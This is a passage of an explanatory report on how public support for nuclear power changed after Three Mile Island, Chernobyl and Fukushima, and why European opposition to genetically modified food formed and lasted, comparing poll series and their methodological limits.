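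*Effects of the Chernobyl accident on public perceptions* is a study of 69 residents of southwestern Washington State, who were questioned five months before the accident and one month after it. The study found that they thought and talked more about their nearby nuclear plant after Chernobyl, but were less inclined to expect cancer or genetic damage from an accident there. On 8 of the 18 measures, people's first answers did not significantly predict their second, so some of these views may have been too unsettled for the accident to change them in any consistent direction. Because the sample was so small, the result is weak evidence that Chernobyl reassured anyone.

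### The dispute over American opinion

Researchers still disagree about whether American support for nuclear power recovered after these accidents. Rosa (2001) argues in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that it did not. He says a large majority of Americans supported nuclear power before Three Mile Island, the public became ambivalent afterwards, and Chernobyl produced a large majority against it that remained almost unchanged. He relies on the Cambridge series, which asked people whether they favoured or opposed building more nuclear plants to deal with the energy crisis. In a national poll in March 1999, 60 percent opposed building more plants, 26 percent favoured it and 14 percent were undecided. The CBS figures show a similar decline in support for new plants, from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent after Three Mile Island and 34 percent after Chernobyl.

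By contrast, Bisconti (2021) writes in *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* that favourable opinion of nuclear energy dipped slightly after Chernobyl and was higher by the autumn, while confidence in the safety of American plants increased. She thinks public opinion depends less on accidents than on whether people believe the country needs nuclear energy.

Bisconti is an industry pollster. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's American trade association, set up the research programme in 1983 to guide its communications, according to Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy*. That is a reason to check her interpretation, but it does not make the figures wrong. More importantly, she and Rosa rely on different questions. Her firm asks whether people favour or oppose "the use of nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity" (full wording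 in Bisconti Research's *Record High Support for Nuclear Energy*, 2024).

Someone who wants to keep the existing reactors running but sees no reason to build more would favour nuclear energy in Bisconti's survey and oppose it in Rosa's. Such people were probably common, since very few Americans wanted to close every plant even in 1979. Rosa and Bisconti could both be right about 1986, because an accident might strengthen opposition to new reactors without persuading people to give up the electricity they already had. On the separate question of a local plant, Gallup found 73 percent opposed in June 1986, up from 60 percent in 1979.

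Nuclear advocates also cited surveys in which large majorities expected nuclear power to be important in meeting the country's future electricity needs. Rosa objected that the question referred only to the "years ahead", whereas a question about building plants concerned the present. It also measured what people expected, which can differ from what they want. Support was higher when a question gave a reason for nuclear power. In March 1999, 42 percent of Americans favoured it as a way of dealing with the pollution that causes climate change, compared with the 26 percent who favoured building more plants when no reason was given. Opposition was only 5 points lower, at 55 percent, so most of the extra support corresponded to a smaller undecided share.

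Neither account is completely right. Bisconti says that support for building more plants took three years to fall after Three Mile Island. That is hard to reconcile with the Harris polls, in which the margin fell by 25 points at once and was negative twice before the end of the year. She attributes the 1982 decline to the end of the energy crisis, after which people no longer saw a need for new plants. This may be why the partial recovery of 1979 did not last. Bisconti Research's own series cannot show which account is right, because it began four years after the accident. Its long-run chart also shows annual averages for the years before 2014, which can hide a drop that lasts only a few weeks.

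Rosa's account probably gives Chernobyl too much weight. In Hohenemser and Renn's figures, American opposition rose by only 6 points, from 43 to 49 percent. Rosa's evidence for the following decade is also thin, since his Cambridge chart ends in early 1990 and his next figure on building plants is from 1999. Opposition to new plants seems to have lasted, but it is less clear that the accidents sustained it, because other reasons for building had weakened too. By Rosa's account, nobody had ordered a new American reactor since 1978, the year before Three Mile Island.

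The American response to Chernobyl may have been mild partly because people learned that the Soviet reactor was different, a distinction they could not draw in 1979, when the accident was at an American plant, Three Mile Island. Within a week of Chernobyl, the industry had placed newspaper advertisements explaining that American plants, unlike Chernobyl, had containment structures, thick barriers meant to keep radioactive material inside. News anchors and even some sceptics of nuclear power made the same comparison. In May 1986, 66 percent of Americans recalled hearing or reading about differences between Soviet and American plants. Bisconti suspects that national pride also made the explanation welcome, a few months after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

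### Whether trust is lost faster than it is gained

A common explanation for lasting damage comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), he argued that trust in those who manage a hazard builds slowly and that a single mistake can destroy it. He thought one reason was that an accident or a lie happens on a particular day and makes news, whereas another day of safe operation is hardly an event.

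Slovic and his colleagues had tested the idea by giving people 45 statements about the management of a nuclear plant and asking how much each would raise or lower their trust. Some statements were favourable (employees were carefully trained) and others were damaging (officials had falsified records). Eiser and White later reanalysed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. On average, the damaging statements lowered trust by 4.73 points and the favourable ones raised it by 3.07.

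The difference is clear, but it may reflect attitudes to nuclear power more than how trust works in general. Many participants probably distrusted the industry to begin with, and people more readily believe news that confirms what they already think. *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) compared nuclear power with the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed more favourably. The imbalance was smaller for pharmaceuticals, and good policies in that industry raised trust more than bad ones lowered it. In a second experiment, good and bad nuclear policies had almost equal effects, while a bad nuclear event had nearly twice the effect of a good one.

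Existing attitudes also mattered in other studies. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found that people who distrusted the nuclear or food industry still trusted it less than others did after hearing good news about it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Those with firm views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views. But among people in the middle, bad news still had more effect than good news. This supports a narrower version of Slovic's claim and is consistent with Hohenemser and Renn's suggestion that the people an accident turned into lasting opponents had been undecided. Majorities that depend on people with weak or recent opinions would then be the most vulnerable to an accident.

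All these experiments relied on participants to predict how their trust would respond to imaginary news, and Verplanken's panel suggests that people are not good at describing even changes they have already been through. Trust in plant managers is also different from support for nuclear power, since a person can distrust the company and still want the electricity.

The polls only partly support Slovic. After Three Mile Island, the Harris margin fell by 25 points within weeks and regained 18 of them by August, so recovery was slower than the loss but not slow. The remaining points were much harder to regain. A year after Chernobyl, opposition was still above its earlier level in every country Hohenemser and Renn examined, and a majority in the United States still opposed new plants in 1999, two decades after Three Mile Island.

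## Fukushima and the return of support for nuclear power

Nuclear power regained support in many countries between the mid-1990s and 2010, as advocates began to present it as a way to generate electricity without adding much to global warming. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the backup electricity supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Reactor cores melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. Support for nuclear power fell again in most of the countries surveyed. In the United States, support took about fourteen years to return to its earlier level, though the accident was probably only one reason for the slow recovery.

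### How far support fell in 2011

The widest survey came from WIN-Gallup International, a polling network unconnected with the American company Gallup. Between 21 March and 10 April 2011, it asked people in 47 countries whether they favoured nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide the world's electricity, and what they had thought before the earthquake. Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017), in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, analysed the answers of 23,331 people in 41 countries and territories, excluding Japan. Support fell from 51 percent before the earthquake, as respondents recalled it, to 46.5 percent after. It did not change in Spain and fell everywhere else, by between 1 point in Colombia and 19 in Iraq.

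The earlier figure came from people's memories after weeks of alarming news. Interviewers first asked for their present view, then whether they had heard of the earthquake and the nuclear accident, and then what they used to think. Latré and colleagues suspect that this order led people to exaggerate how much they had changed, although research on longer intervals more often finds that people understate their change. In Verplanken's Dutch panel after Chernobyl, the changes people reported hardly matched the changes in their answers.

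Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, avoided the problem by using polls from before and after the accident. They drew on a database covering 60 countries from 1977 to 2016, with many gaps, and gave each country a score for each year in which it had a poll:

acceptance = % in favour / (% in favour + % opposed)

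Acceptance is measured here as the share in favour among people who took a side, so a country with 45 percent in favour and 35 percent opposed would score 0.56. Across 23 countries polled between 1999 and 2012, acceptance was an estimated 0.09 lower after the Fukushima accident. In the two years before the accident, the average had moved by 0.005 or less.

Bauer and colleagues say that people asked afterwards overestimate how much their opinion changed, but the averages don't clearly support this. The recalled fall of 4.5 points is half the fall of 9 points (0.09) in Bauer and colleagues' own data. The two studies cover different countries, so the comparison is rough, but people could have misremembered in either direction.

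Their database combines questions about using nuclear energy, building more plants and having a plant nearby, and where a country had several polls in one year, they kept only the most favourable result. If the only poll before the accident was about use and the only one after it was about new plants, acceptance would appear to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. In Lithuania, support went from 19 points above opposition to 80 points below it, a swing so large that a change of question may account for part of it.

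Chernobyl had a larger effect than Fukushima on the same measure. The median year-to-year fall was 0.33 in 17 countries after Chernobyl, 0.17 in 32 countries after Fukushima, and 0.11 in 11 countries after Three Mile Island.

### Why some countries reacted more strongly

*Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2013) had already used the WIN-Gallup poll to compare 42 countries. Latré and colleagues reanalysed that poll, while Bauer and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own data for 28 countries, again without Japan. The table lists the factors associated with a larger or smaller fall in support in each study.

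| Possible influence | Kim and colleagues | Latré and colleagues | Bauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from Fukushima | Larger falls farther away | Larger falls nearby | No significant effect |
| Having nuclear reactors | No significant effect | No significant effect | Smaller falls |
| High nuclear share of electricity | Smaller falls | No significant effect | No significant effect |
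| Less press freedom | Larger falls | No significant effect | Smaller falls |

Kim and colleagues used the same poll as Latré and colleagues but reached the opposite conclusion about distance. Latré and colleagues attribute the difference to their statistical method, which allows for the tendency of people in the same country to resemble each other. But their result depends on a few of Japan's neighbours, since distance no longer had a significant effect when China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam were excluded. After the accident, support fell 14 points from 84 percent in China and 12 points from 87 percent in South Korea.

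People in those countries may have feared radiation, as many Europeans had after Chernobyl. They also had reasons to reconsider their own governments' plans, because much of Asia was building or considering reactors in 2011, often in places exposed to earthquakes or tsunamis. European countries are all thousands of kilometres from Fukushima, so distance can hardly explain the differences among them.

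Latré and colleagues also tested whether support fell more where nuclear power was already a prominent issue, using reactors under construction as a rough indicator of prominence. Support fell more in countries that were building reactors, but this result disappeared when they left out China and Russia. They concluded that national circumstances help explain a country's level of support for nuclear power, but explain little of how much support it loses after an accident.

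Bauer and colleagues argue instead that people far from an accident interpret the news through what their society remembers about nuclear power, since they cannot react to the radiation itself. If so, a country's response to Chernobyl should predict its response to Fukushima 25 years later. In the 11 countries with data on both accidents, the correlation was 0.84. Italy reacted most strongly both times. But responses to Three Mile Island did not predict responses to Fukushima.

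This is the most striking result in the three studies, but it is based on only 11 countries. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.48 to 0.96, so the link is probably real but may be only moderate. Memory is also only one possible explanation. Bauer and colleagues measured earlier poll results, and any lasting national trait, such as a strong anti-nuclear movement, could make a country react sharply to both accidents.

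Their evidence on the years just before Fukushima is harder to interpret. Across 31 countries, those where acceptance rose more steeply from 1996 to 2010 tended to see slightly smaller falls in 2011. In the smaller groups of 23 and 11 countries that they examined more closely, steeper rises tended to be followed by larger falls, which they attribute to disappointed hopes. Chance could produce the same pattern, because if the last polls before the accident happened to be unusually favourable, both the earlier rise and the later fall would look steeper.

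News coverage may explain some of the differences that the national statistics don't. Latré and colleagues cite research showing that many newspaper articles in Germany and Belgium focused on what Fukushima meant for their own country, while British newspapers did so less. Other surveys found that support fell in Belgium and changed little or not at all in Britain.

### The years after the accident

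Switzerland is a good place to see whether the reaction faded, because opinion there had been closely divided. In February 2011, a month before the accident, 51.2 percent of voters in the canton of Bern backed a new nuclear plant to replace an old one. In a yearly survey, average worry about radioactive contamination stayed between 4.9 and 5.3 on a ten-point scale from 2003 to 2010, then rose from 5.1 in 2010 to 5.7 in 2011.

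Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic (2016), in *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, put the same question to new samples of Swiss residents in 2012, 2013 and 2014. On a scale from 1 (in favour) to 4 (against), the average was 2.9, 2.9 and 2.8. The last change was statistically significant but very small, and the average was still on the negative side of the midpoint, 2.5. Within a year of the accident, Swiss newspapers were again writing about the benefits of nuclear energy about as often as before, but by 2014 residents had hardly become more favourable.

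The surveys began a year after the accident, so they cannot show how much of this opposition was new. In all three years, the best predictor of people's opinion was whether they thought the benefits of nuclear energy justified its risks. Knowing whether they lived in a canton with a nuclear plant did not usefully improve the predictions.

American support declined for longer. Soni (2018), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, compiled seven years of polls and found that support fell gradually after Fukushima and had not returned to its earlier level. Soni could not tell whether the accident was the only cause.

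Gallup's long-running question on whether Americans favour using nuclear energy for electricity suggests that major accidents alone do not explain changes in opinion. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* reports that 57 percent were in favour in 1994, but that opinion was evenly divided by 2001, although nothing comparable to Three Mile Island or Chernobyl had happened in between. Supporters outnumbered opponents from 2004 to 2015, including the four years after Fukushima, with a record 62 percent in favour in 2010. 2016 is the only year so far in which a majority opposed nuclear energy.

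Petrol was relatively cheap in 2016, and Gallup thinks Americans therefore felt less need for other sources of energy. Fukushima may still have contributed, since hostility in Verplanken's panel also grew long after Chernobyl. But an accident five years earlier does not explain why the majority turned against nuclear power in 2016. The decline also looks larger because it is measured from 2010, when support was the highest Gallup had recorded.

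This series poses a problem for designing a sustained-majority rule. A rule that required supporters of nuclear power to outnumber opponents for ten years would have been satisfied in 2014, despite a major accident partway through the period, but in 2016 a majority was opposed.

### How much American support has returned

Gallup found opinion divided again in 2019 and 2022. Support then rose to 55 percent in 2023 and 61 percent in 2025, one point below the record. Support also recovered on other poll questions, but its level varied widely from one question to another.

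| Question | Earlier support | Latest support |
|---|---|---|
| Favour using nuclear energy (Gallup) | 51% (2022) | 61% (2025) |
| Favour more nuclear plants (Pew Research Center) | 43% (2020) | 59% (2025) |
| Want more emphasis on nuclear power (Gallup) | 39% (2021) | 46% (2026) |
| Favour a plant in their own area (Gallup) | 40% (2007) | 45% (2026) |

The rise in support for new plants is the most notable, because that support had seemed to suffer the most lasting damage from the earlier accidents. In March 1999, only 26 percent of Americans favoured building more plants, according to Rosa, though that poll was worded differently. Pew Research Center found that support rose by about the same amount in both parties between 2020 and 2025, reaching 69 percent among Republicans and 52 percent among Democrats.

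Support for government help is lower than support for new reactors. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) reports that 54 percent of Republicans and 38 percent of Democrats wanted the federal government to encourage nuclear power, but no majority overall did. Some people who favor new reactors apparently do not want the government to promote them.

Opposition to a local plant has weakened but not disappeared. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 53 percent opposed building one in their area in March 2026, compared with between 55 and 63 percent in five polls from 2001 to 2007 (Gallup 2026, full results). Opponents led by 8 points in the latest poll, just enough to distinguish the result from an even split given the margin of error of 4 points. Even among those who wanted more emphasis on nuclear power,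 29 percent, or about 13 percent of the public, did not favour a plant nearby.

The *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) asked almost the same question as Gallup and found higher support, with 77 percent in favour of using nuclear energy in May 2026. The year between the polls doesn't explain the whole gap, because Bisconti also found less opposition than Gallup in 2025 (28 percent compared with 35 percent). Bisconti uses an online panel, while Gallup interviews people by telephone.

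Her question about new plants also produces more support than other questions do. In 1998, 47 percent agreed that "we should definitely build more nuclear power plants in the future", 21 points more than favoured new plants in Rosa's poll a few months later. People tend to agree with statements that interviewers read to them, which may explain part of this difference. But agreement with Bisconti's statement had risen 24 points to 71 percent by 2026, and the wording cannot explain that rise because it did not change.

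### Energy prices and the war in Ukraine

Gallup observed in *Americans' Support for Nuclear Energy Highest in a Decade* (2023) that support had generally been higher when oil was expensive. It warned that majority opposition could return if petrol became cheap again.

Later polling does not fit this explanation well. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of Americans who worried a great deal about the availability and affordability of energy fell from 47 to 35 percent. If that worry were the main cause of support for nuclear energy, support should have fallen too, but it rose by 10 points. Prices may have helped start the recovery without being needed to sustain it. Gallup's series also has few readings, and it is easy to find a price change that matches a turn in opinion after the fact.

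Prices may again have influenced the latest polls. Pew and Gallup both interviewed people in March 2026, when a military conflict between the United States and Iran had made petrol more expensive. In May, 86 percent of Bisconti's respondents called energy a serious problem. Of those who thought it very serious, 44 percent strongly favoured nuclear energy, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. This is consistent with her view that need drives support, though people who follow energy issues closely might be more likely to hold both opinions.

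Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gives a clearer test, because it threatened Europe's gas supply and raised prices in several countries at once. *A return to grace for nuclear power in European public opinion* (Brugidou and Bouillet, 2023) compares surveys from 2021 and 2022. Support for nuclear power rose by 18 points in Italy, 15 in Germany, 14 in the United Kingdom, 13 in Spain and 12 in Belgium. Italy and Germany, where support rose most of the five, had long been hostile to nuclear power and had decided to do without it.

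Support for fossil fuels also increased. On average, support for nuclear power rose by 28 percent relative to its previous level, compared with 18 percent for gas-fired power stations and 39 percent for coal. Coal's large relative rise may partly reflect a low starting point. Still, when people become more favourable to coal and nuclear power in the same year, it is most likely because they want more energy from almost any source, and their view of reactor safety may not have changed.

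The recovery began before the war, however. Brugidou and Bouillet note that several other surveys had shown support rising gradually since 2019. Their own comparison ends in 2022, at the height of the energy crisis, so it cannot show how much of the increase outlasted it.

In France, a separate survey in June 2022 found that 53 percent favoured using nuclear power for future electricity needs, up 15 points in a year. The war in Ukraine may not have been the only cause, because energy had also been an issue in that spring's presidential election. After respondents read one case for relying entirely on renewable energy and one for combining it with nuclear power, support rose another 5 points. The same exercise had not changed overall support in 2020, which suggests that the arguments for nuclear power had become more persuasive in the new circumstances.

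### Climate, parties and fading memories

Supporters most often cite climate change as their reason. When Pew Research Center asked Americans who favoured more nuclear plants why they did, 40 percent mentioned clean or low-carbon energy. Among opponents, 44 percent mentioned safety.

But climate concern cannot easily explain the rise among Republicans. In March 2026, 71 percent of them thought the country should prioritize oil, coal and natural gas over wind and solar, twice the share in 2020. Their support for new nuclear plants rose by 16 points between 2020 and 2025, while their support for wind and solar fell sharply. Many Democrats may have come to accept nuclear power because it is low-carbon, while Republicans seem more likely to value its reliability.

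Party leaders may have influenced both groups, since each party's supporters became more favourable around the time their own president was promoting nuclear power. President Biden's administration committed more than $1 billion to keeping nuclear plants open at the start of Gallup's 2023 poll. Democratic support in that poll was higher than a year earlier, while Republican support had not changed significantly. By March 2025, two months into President Trump's second term, Republican support had risen from 62 to 74 percent and Democratic support was still 46 percent.

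That is suggestive, but Gallup did not ask the question in 2024, so the Republican increase may have come before Trump returned to office. Support also rose by 8 points among independents. In Europe, support rose in 2022 on both the left and the right, and most noticeably among people with no party.

If party leadership does matter, bipartisan support in Washington is probably helping to sustain the present majority, and a change of position by one party could quickly weaken it. Republican opinion on renewable energy shows how fast support can fall. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Republicans who wanted the country to prioritize wind and solar power over fossil fuels fell from 65 percent in 2020 to 28 percent in 2026.

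Fading memory is the explanation with the least evidence. If it were right, support would have recovered gradually as the accident receded, but American support was lower in 2016 than in the first years after Fukushima, and Swiss opinion hardly moved between 2012 and 2014. Republicans under 30, who are too young to remember Chernobyl, are also less likely than Republicans over 65 to favour new plants. Forgetting may still have made the recovery possible, since people worried about their energy bills might have been less receptive to nuclear power if Fukushima had still been in the news.

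The renewed support also seems rather easy to change. In Bisconti's 2026 survey, 65 percent of respondents only "somewhat" favoured or opposed nuclear energy, and she describes people in the middle as having uncertain and highly changeable opinions. The year before, she showed respondents one chart comparing how steadily different clean energy sources run, and within the same interview strong support rose from 29 to 44 percent and opposition fell from 28 to 15 percent. She did not report whether the effect lasted. Poortinga and Pidgeon found that bad news weighs more heavily with people in the middle, which suggests that another accident could move many of the same people back.

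## Opposition that forms early and stays, as with genetically modified food

Nuclear power regained much of the support it lost after its accidents. Genetically modified (GM) food, made from plants or microorganisms whose genes scientists have altered, had no comparable accident, but European support for it fell in the late 1990s and was even lower in 2010. The main record is the Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey series, which covered biotechnology seven times between 1991 and 2010.

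### European support from 1991 to 2010

The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* reports on the last of the seven surveys, for which interviewers questioned about 30,800 people in 32 countries. Across the EU, 23 percent agreed that GM food should be encouraged, 61 percent disagreed and 16 percent didn't know. (The report's text gives 27 and 57 percent, but those figures match its chart for 2005.) Even among people with an opinion, supporters were not a majority in any country. The UK came closest, at 44 percent.

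The table below leaves out people who answered "don't know". Because the EU grew from 12 to 27 members over the period, the second column is a simple average for the 12 countries that belonged throughout, with each country counted equally. The last column gives the same 12-country average for an index of optimism about biotechnology in general. Interviewers asked whether it would improve life over the next 20 years, have no effect or make things worse, and the index is:

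optimism = 100 × (% expecting improvement − % expecting harm) / % with an opinion

| Year | Support for GM food, 12 countries | Germany | Spain | UK | Optimism about biotechnology, 12 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | – | – | – | – | 54 |
| 1993 | – | – | – | – | 46 |
| 1996 | 52% | 47% | 66% | 52% | 38 |
| 1999 | 40% | 42% | 58% | 37% | 22 |
| 2002 | 42% | 40% | 61% | 46% | 35 |
| 2005 | 33% | 22% | 53% | 35% | 52 |
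| 2010 | 28% | 22% | 35% | 44% | 43 |

The first two surveys asked whether research on food was "worthwhile and should be encouraged". Marlier (1994), in *Biotechnology and genetic engineering*, gives no percentages for that question but says opinion was mixed both times, while people tended to approve of most other uses.

Opposition to GM food formed early in the product's life, but in several European countries it replaced a majority in favour. In 1996, most people with an opinion supported GM food in eight of the 15 countries then in the EU. In 1999, only three of those countries still had a majority in favour. The number rose to five in 2002, then fell to two in 2005 and none in 2010.

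Spain is a difficult case for a sustained-majority rule. Supporters of genetically modified food were in the majority in four successive surveys over nine years, which would satisfy a fairly demanding version of the rule, but five years later support had fallen to 35 percent.

### How wording and undecided people affect the trend

Part of the later decline may come from a change in how interviewers described GM food. In 1999 they described using "modern biotechnology" to make food higher in protein, for example, or make it keep longer or taste different. In 2010 they described plants or microorganisms "changed by altering their genes", for example to resist disease, improve quality or grow faster. The later description lists fewer benefits for shoppers. It also mentions genes, and Marlier had found that people had worse associations with "genetic engineering" than with "biotechnology". The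 evidence for the fall between 1996 and 1999 is stronger, because the researchers treated those two surveys as comparable.

The national figures are also fairly imprecise. In 2010 only half of each sample, roughly 500 people per country, answered the questions about GM food. If the 2005 samples were no larger, a country's 2005 and 2010 results would have to differ by about 7 points to be distinguishable from chance, or about 8 with a design effect of 1.5. Spain's 18-point fall after 2005 is well above both thresholds, but the UK's 9-point rise is only just above them. British opinion seems to have been less settled than most. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues found less opposition there after 1999 and thought the public was still open to persuasion (*Climate change for biotechnology?*, 2003).

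Undecided people matter even more to the results. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, reports that opponents rose from 39 percent of the "decided public" in 1996 to 53 percent in 1999. This group includes only people who said whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging, and whose four answers fit one of three common patterns. Supporters gave favourable answers to all four questions, "risk tolerant" supporters saw a risk but were otherwise favourable, and opponents gave unfavourable answers to all four.

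By 1999 only 45 percent of the whole sample fitted any of these patterns. Opponents were a majority of that group but only 24 percent of everyone interviewed. Many of the people who fitted none of the patterns may also have disliked GM food, for instance those who thought it useless and wrong but not dangerous. Pincock, who apparently used the same three groups, reported in *More Europeans back biotech* that in 2005 opponents were 58 percent of people who had made up their minds.

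### Opposition to one product and optimism about the field

Optimism about biotechnology fell by more than half between 1991 and 1999. By 2005 it had almost returned to its 1991 level, but support for GM food was lower than in 1999. The two diverged most in Greece, where the optimism index fell from 70 in 1991 to −33 in 1999 but was back up to 35 in 2010. Support for GM food there fell from 49 percent in 1996 to 21 percent in 1999 and 10 percent in 2010.

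Biotechnology's medical uses help to explain how people could be hopeful about it and still not want it in food. In 1999, Europeans strongly supported genetic tests for inherited disease and the use of modified bacteria to make drugs such as insulin. In 2010, 63 percent approved of research on embryonic stem cells, most of them only if strict laws governed it.

Optimism slipped again after 2005, as the share of people expecting biotechnology to make things worse rose from 12 to 20 percent. A change in the question's wording may have contributed here too. Up to 2005, half the sample heard the term "biotechnology" and the other half "genetic engineering", but in 2010 everyone heard both terms.

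General optimism was a misleading guide to whether Europeans accepted GM food in 2005. Polls about artificial intelligence in general could be similarly misleading about superintelligence.

### Whether people saw any use in GM food

Gaskell explained opposition to GM food by arguing that people support a technology only if they consider it useful. In his account, they will tolerate some risk in exchange for a benefit but won't accept even a small risk if they see no benefit. The first GM crops mainly helped farmers, by resisting pests or weedkillers, while shoppers got food that looked and tasted much the same. Companies and regulators often assumed instead that the public misjudged the risks and that better information would correct the mistake.

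Gaskell, Allum and colleagues found this reasoning in group discussions in ten countries (*GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, 2004). Participants asked why anyone would modify food that was already good and plentiful. The researchers then used the 1999 Eurobarometer to sort respondents by whether they thought GM food would benefit many people and whether they thought it posed a risk to future generations.

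| View of GM food | Share of sample | Willing to encourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk but no benefit | 62% | 17% at most |
| Both benefit and risk | 18% | 52% |
| Benefit but no risk | 14% | 81% |
| Neither | 6% | – |

Among people who saw a risk, those who also saw a benefit were at least 35 percentage points more likely to support GM food. Among people who saw a benefit, those who saw no risk were 29 points more likely to support it than those who saw one. Both beliefs evidently mattered, and by these figures benefit mattered only somewhat more. The finding that so few people saw any benefit is more important for Gaskell's account.

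The 2010 survey gives his account less support. The researchers, again led by Gaskell, found that belief in the food's safety was by far the strongest predictor of support, and perceived benefit was a much weaker one. The questions had changed, which could explain some of the difference. In both surveys, people who disliked GM food for some other reason may have answered that it was useless and unsafe, so neither analysis can establish what caused their opposition.

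Describing a benefit also raised support less than the account would suggest. Interviewers in 2010 told people about apple trees modified to resist disease, which would let growers use less pesticide and leave very little residue on the fruit. If the added gene came from another species, such as a bacterium or an animal, 33 percent of those with an opinion supported the idea, only 6 points more than supported GM food in general. If it came from a wild apple, support was 55 percent, with majorities in 24 countries. The benefit was the same in both cases, so people seem to have cared a good deal about where the gene came from; 78 percent called the first method unnatural, compared with 57 percent for the second.

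In a 15-country survey reported by Patel in 1998, only three in ten people said they would want to buy GM fruit if it tasted better. GM food probably had so few committed defenders in Europe because it was of little use. But many supporters were also uneasy about altering nature, and in 1999 half of them agreed that GM food threatened the natural order.

### BSE, campaigns and the moratorium

GM food reached Europe around the time of the crisis over BSE (bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or "mad cow disease"). In 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government acknowledged that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. Gaskell thought that BSE and other food scares had made people warier about what they ate, which would explain why Europeans in 1999 were neutral about GM crops but opposed to GM food. Many governments were also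 promoting biotechnology while regulating it, which gave people a reason to doubt their impartiality.

Distrust may explain why opposition to GM food formed, but not so well why it lasted. The European Commission's report found that trust in the biotechnology industry rose strongly between 1999 and 2010, and trust in national governments as regulators rose after 2005. Support for GM food fell over the same years, so the slow return of trust that Slovic described cannot explain the decline.

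Campaigners and shops probably did more to make the opposition last. In Greece an intensive campaign led to supermarket boycotts, which Gaskell suggests may account for the collapse in support there. In the UK a small supermarket chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace announced that its products would contain no GM ingredients. Larger chains followed, more because they feared losing customers than because they thought the ingredients were unsafe. But shoppers told Gaskell's interviewers, "Well, that is just what we thought," taking the withdrawals as confirmation that something had been wrong.

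From late 1998 to 2004, EU governments also stopped approving new GM crops. This halt became known as the de facto moratorium because no law had established it. Even in 2010, only two GM crops were approved for cultivation in the EU, and six countries had national bans. EU farmers planted about 95,000 hectares of GM crops in 2009, compared with 134 million worldwide.

As a result, most Europeans never had the chance to buy food labelled as GM, eat it for some years and see whether anything happened. According to the familiarity hypothesis, that experience should have increased acceptance. They did have plenty of information. By 2010, 82 percent had heard of GM food and more than half had discussed it or looked it up, but their views differed only slightly from everyone else's. Most people with a science degree did not support it either.

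Lack of experience with GM food is a plausible reason why opinion did not recover, but the European evidence is hard to interpret. Support in 2010 was generally higher in countries where farmers grew GM crops than in countries that banned them, but existing opinion may have influenced whether countries grew or banned the crops. In 1996, when Europe had hardly any GM crops to grow or ban, Spain already had the highest support in the EU and Austria the lowest. Spain later became the EU's main grower, and Austria banned the crops. Spanish support fell after 2005 even though farmers there grew GM maize, but much of that maize was used as animal feed, so growing it gave shoppers little experience of GM food.

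### The American comparison

GM food went on sale in the United States in the 1990s and stayed on the market. Regulators had set their rules before the crops arrived, and the public seemed unworried. By 2000, however, Gaskell saw signs that the European controversy was making Americans more uneasy, and some manufacturers had switched to non-GM ingredients for baby food.

Americans became more worried about the health effects of genetically modified food between 2016 and 2019, although by 2019 they had been eating GM ingredients for more than 20 years. Pew Research Center asked whether foods with GM ingredients were better or worse for health than foods without them. In 2016, 39 percent said they were worse, and in 2019, 51 percent did. Only 7 percent in 2019 said they were better.

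But many of them did not know it. In 2006 only about a quarter of people surveyed by the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, a research project, said they had ever eaten GM food, although most processed food on sale contained GM ingredients. Federal law did not require manufacturers to disclose those ingredients until 2022. Someone who has unknowingly eaten GM maize for two decades has learned nothing about it, unlike parents who conceived through IVF, who know they used it and can tell their friends.

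The American case therefore rules out a simple version of the familiarity hypothesis, in which use alone brings approval. It leaves open whether people would have come to accept GM food if they had known they were eating it. Americans bought it in enormous quantities while many of them believed it was bad for them, which shows that a technology can become part of everyday life without public approval. Sales figures would have been a poor measure of public buy-in.

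### Surveys since 2019

European concern about GM food seemed to have fallen sharply by 2019. In 2010, a separate Eurobarometer on food risks found that 66 percent of people in the EU were worried about GM organisms in food or drink. In the 2019 survey for the European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser on food, 27 percent named GM ingredients as a concern.

These figures measure different things. In 2010 people rated how worried they were about each possible risk. In 2019 they chose the few that concerned them most from the ones they had heard of, so someone who was fairly worried about GM ingredients but more worried about pesticides and antibiotics might not have chosen GM ingredients. The change in the question could account for most of the drop.

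When pollsters asked about GM food directly, they still found widespread distrust. In 2019 and 2020, Pew Research Center surveyed people in 20 countries, including several in Europe. In the median country, 48 percent said GM foods were generally unsafe to eat and 13 percent said they were safe, while most of the others said they did not know enough to judge. In the United States, 38 percent said unsafe and 27 percent said safe. Europeans probably worried about GM food less than they once had, because few new products or campaigns reminded them of it, but there is little sign that most had come to think it safe.

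Gene editing could test how far that distrust extends. It lets breeders make precise changes to a plant's own DNA, often without adding genes from another species. In the 2019 European survey, only 21 percent of respondents had heard of its use in food, and 4 percent named it as a concern. This low level of concern is weak evidence of acceptance, because most people had no opinion on it.

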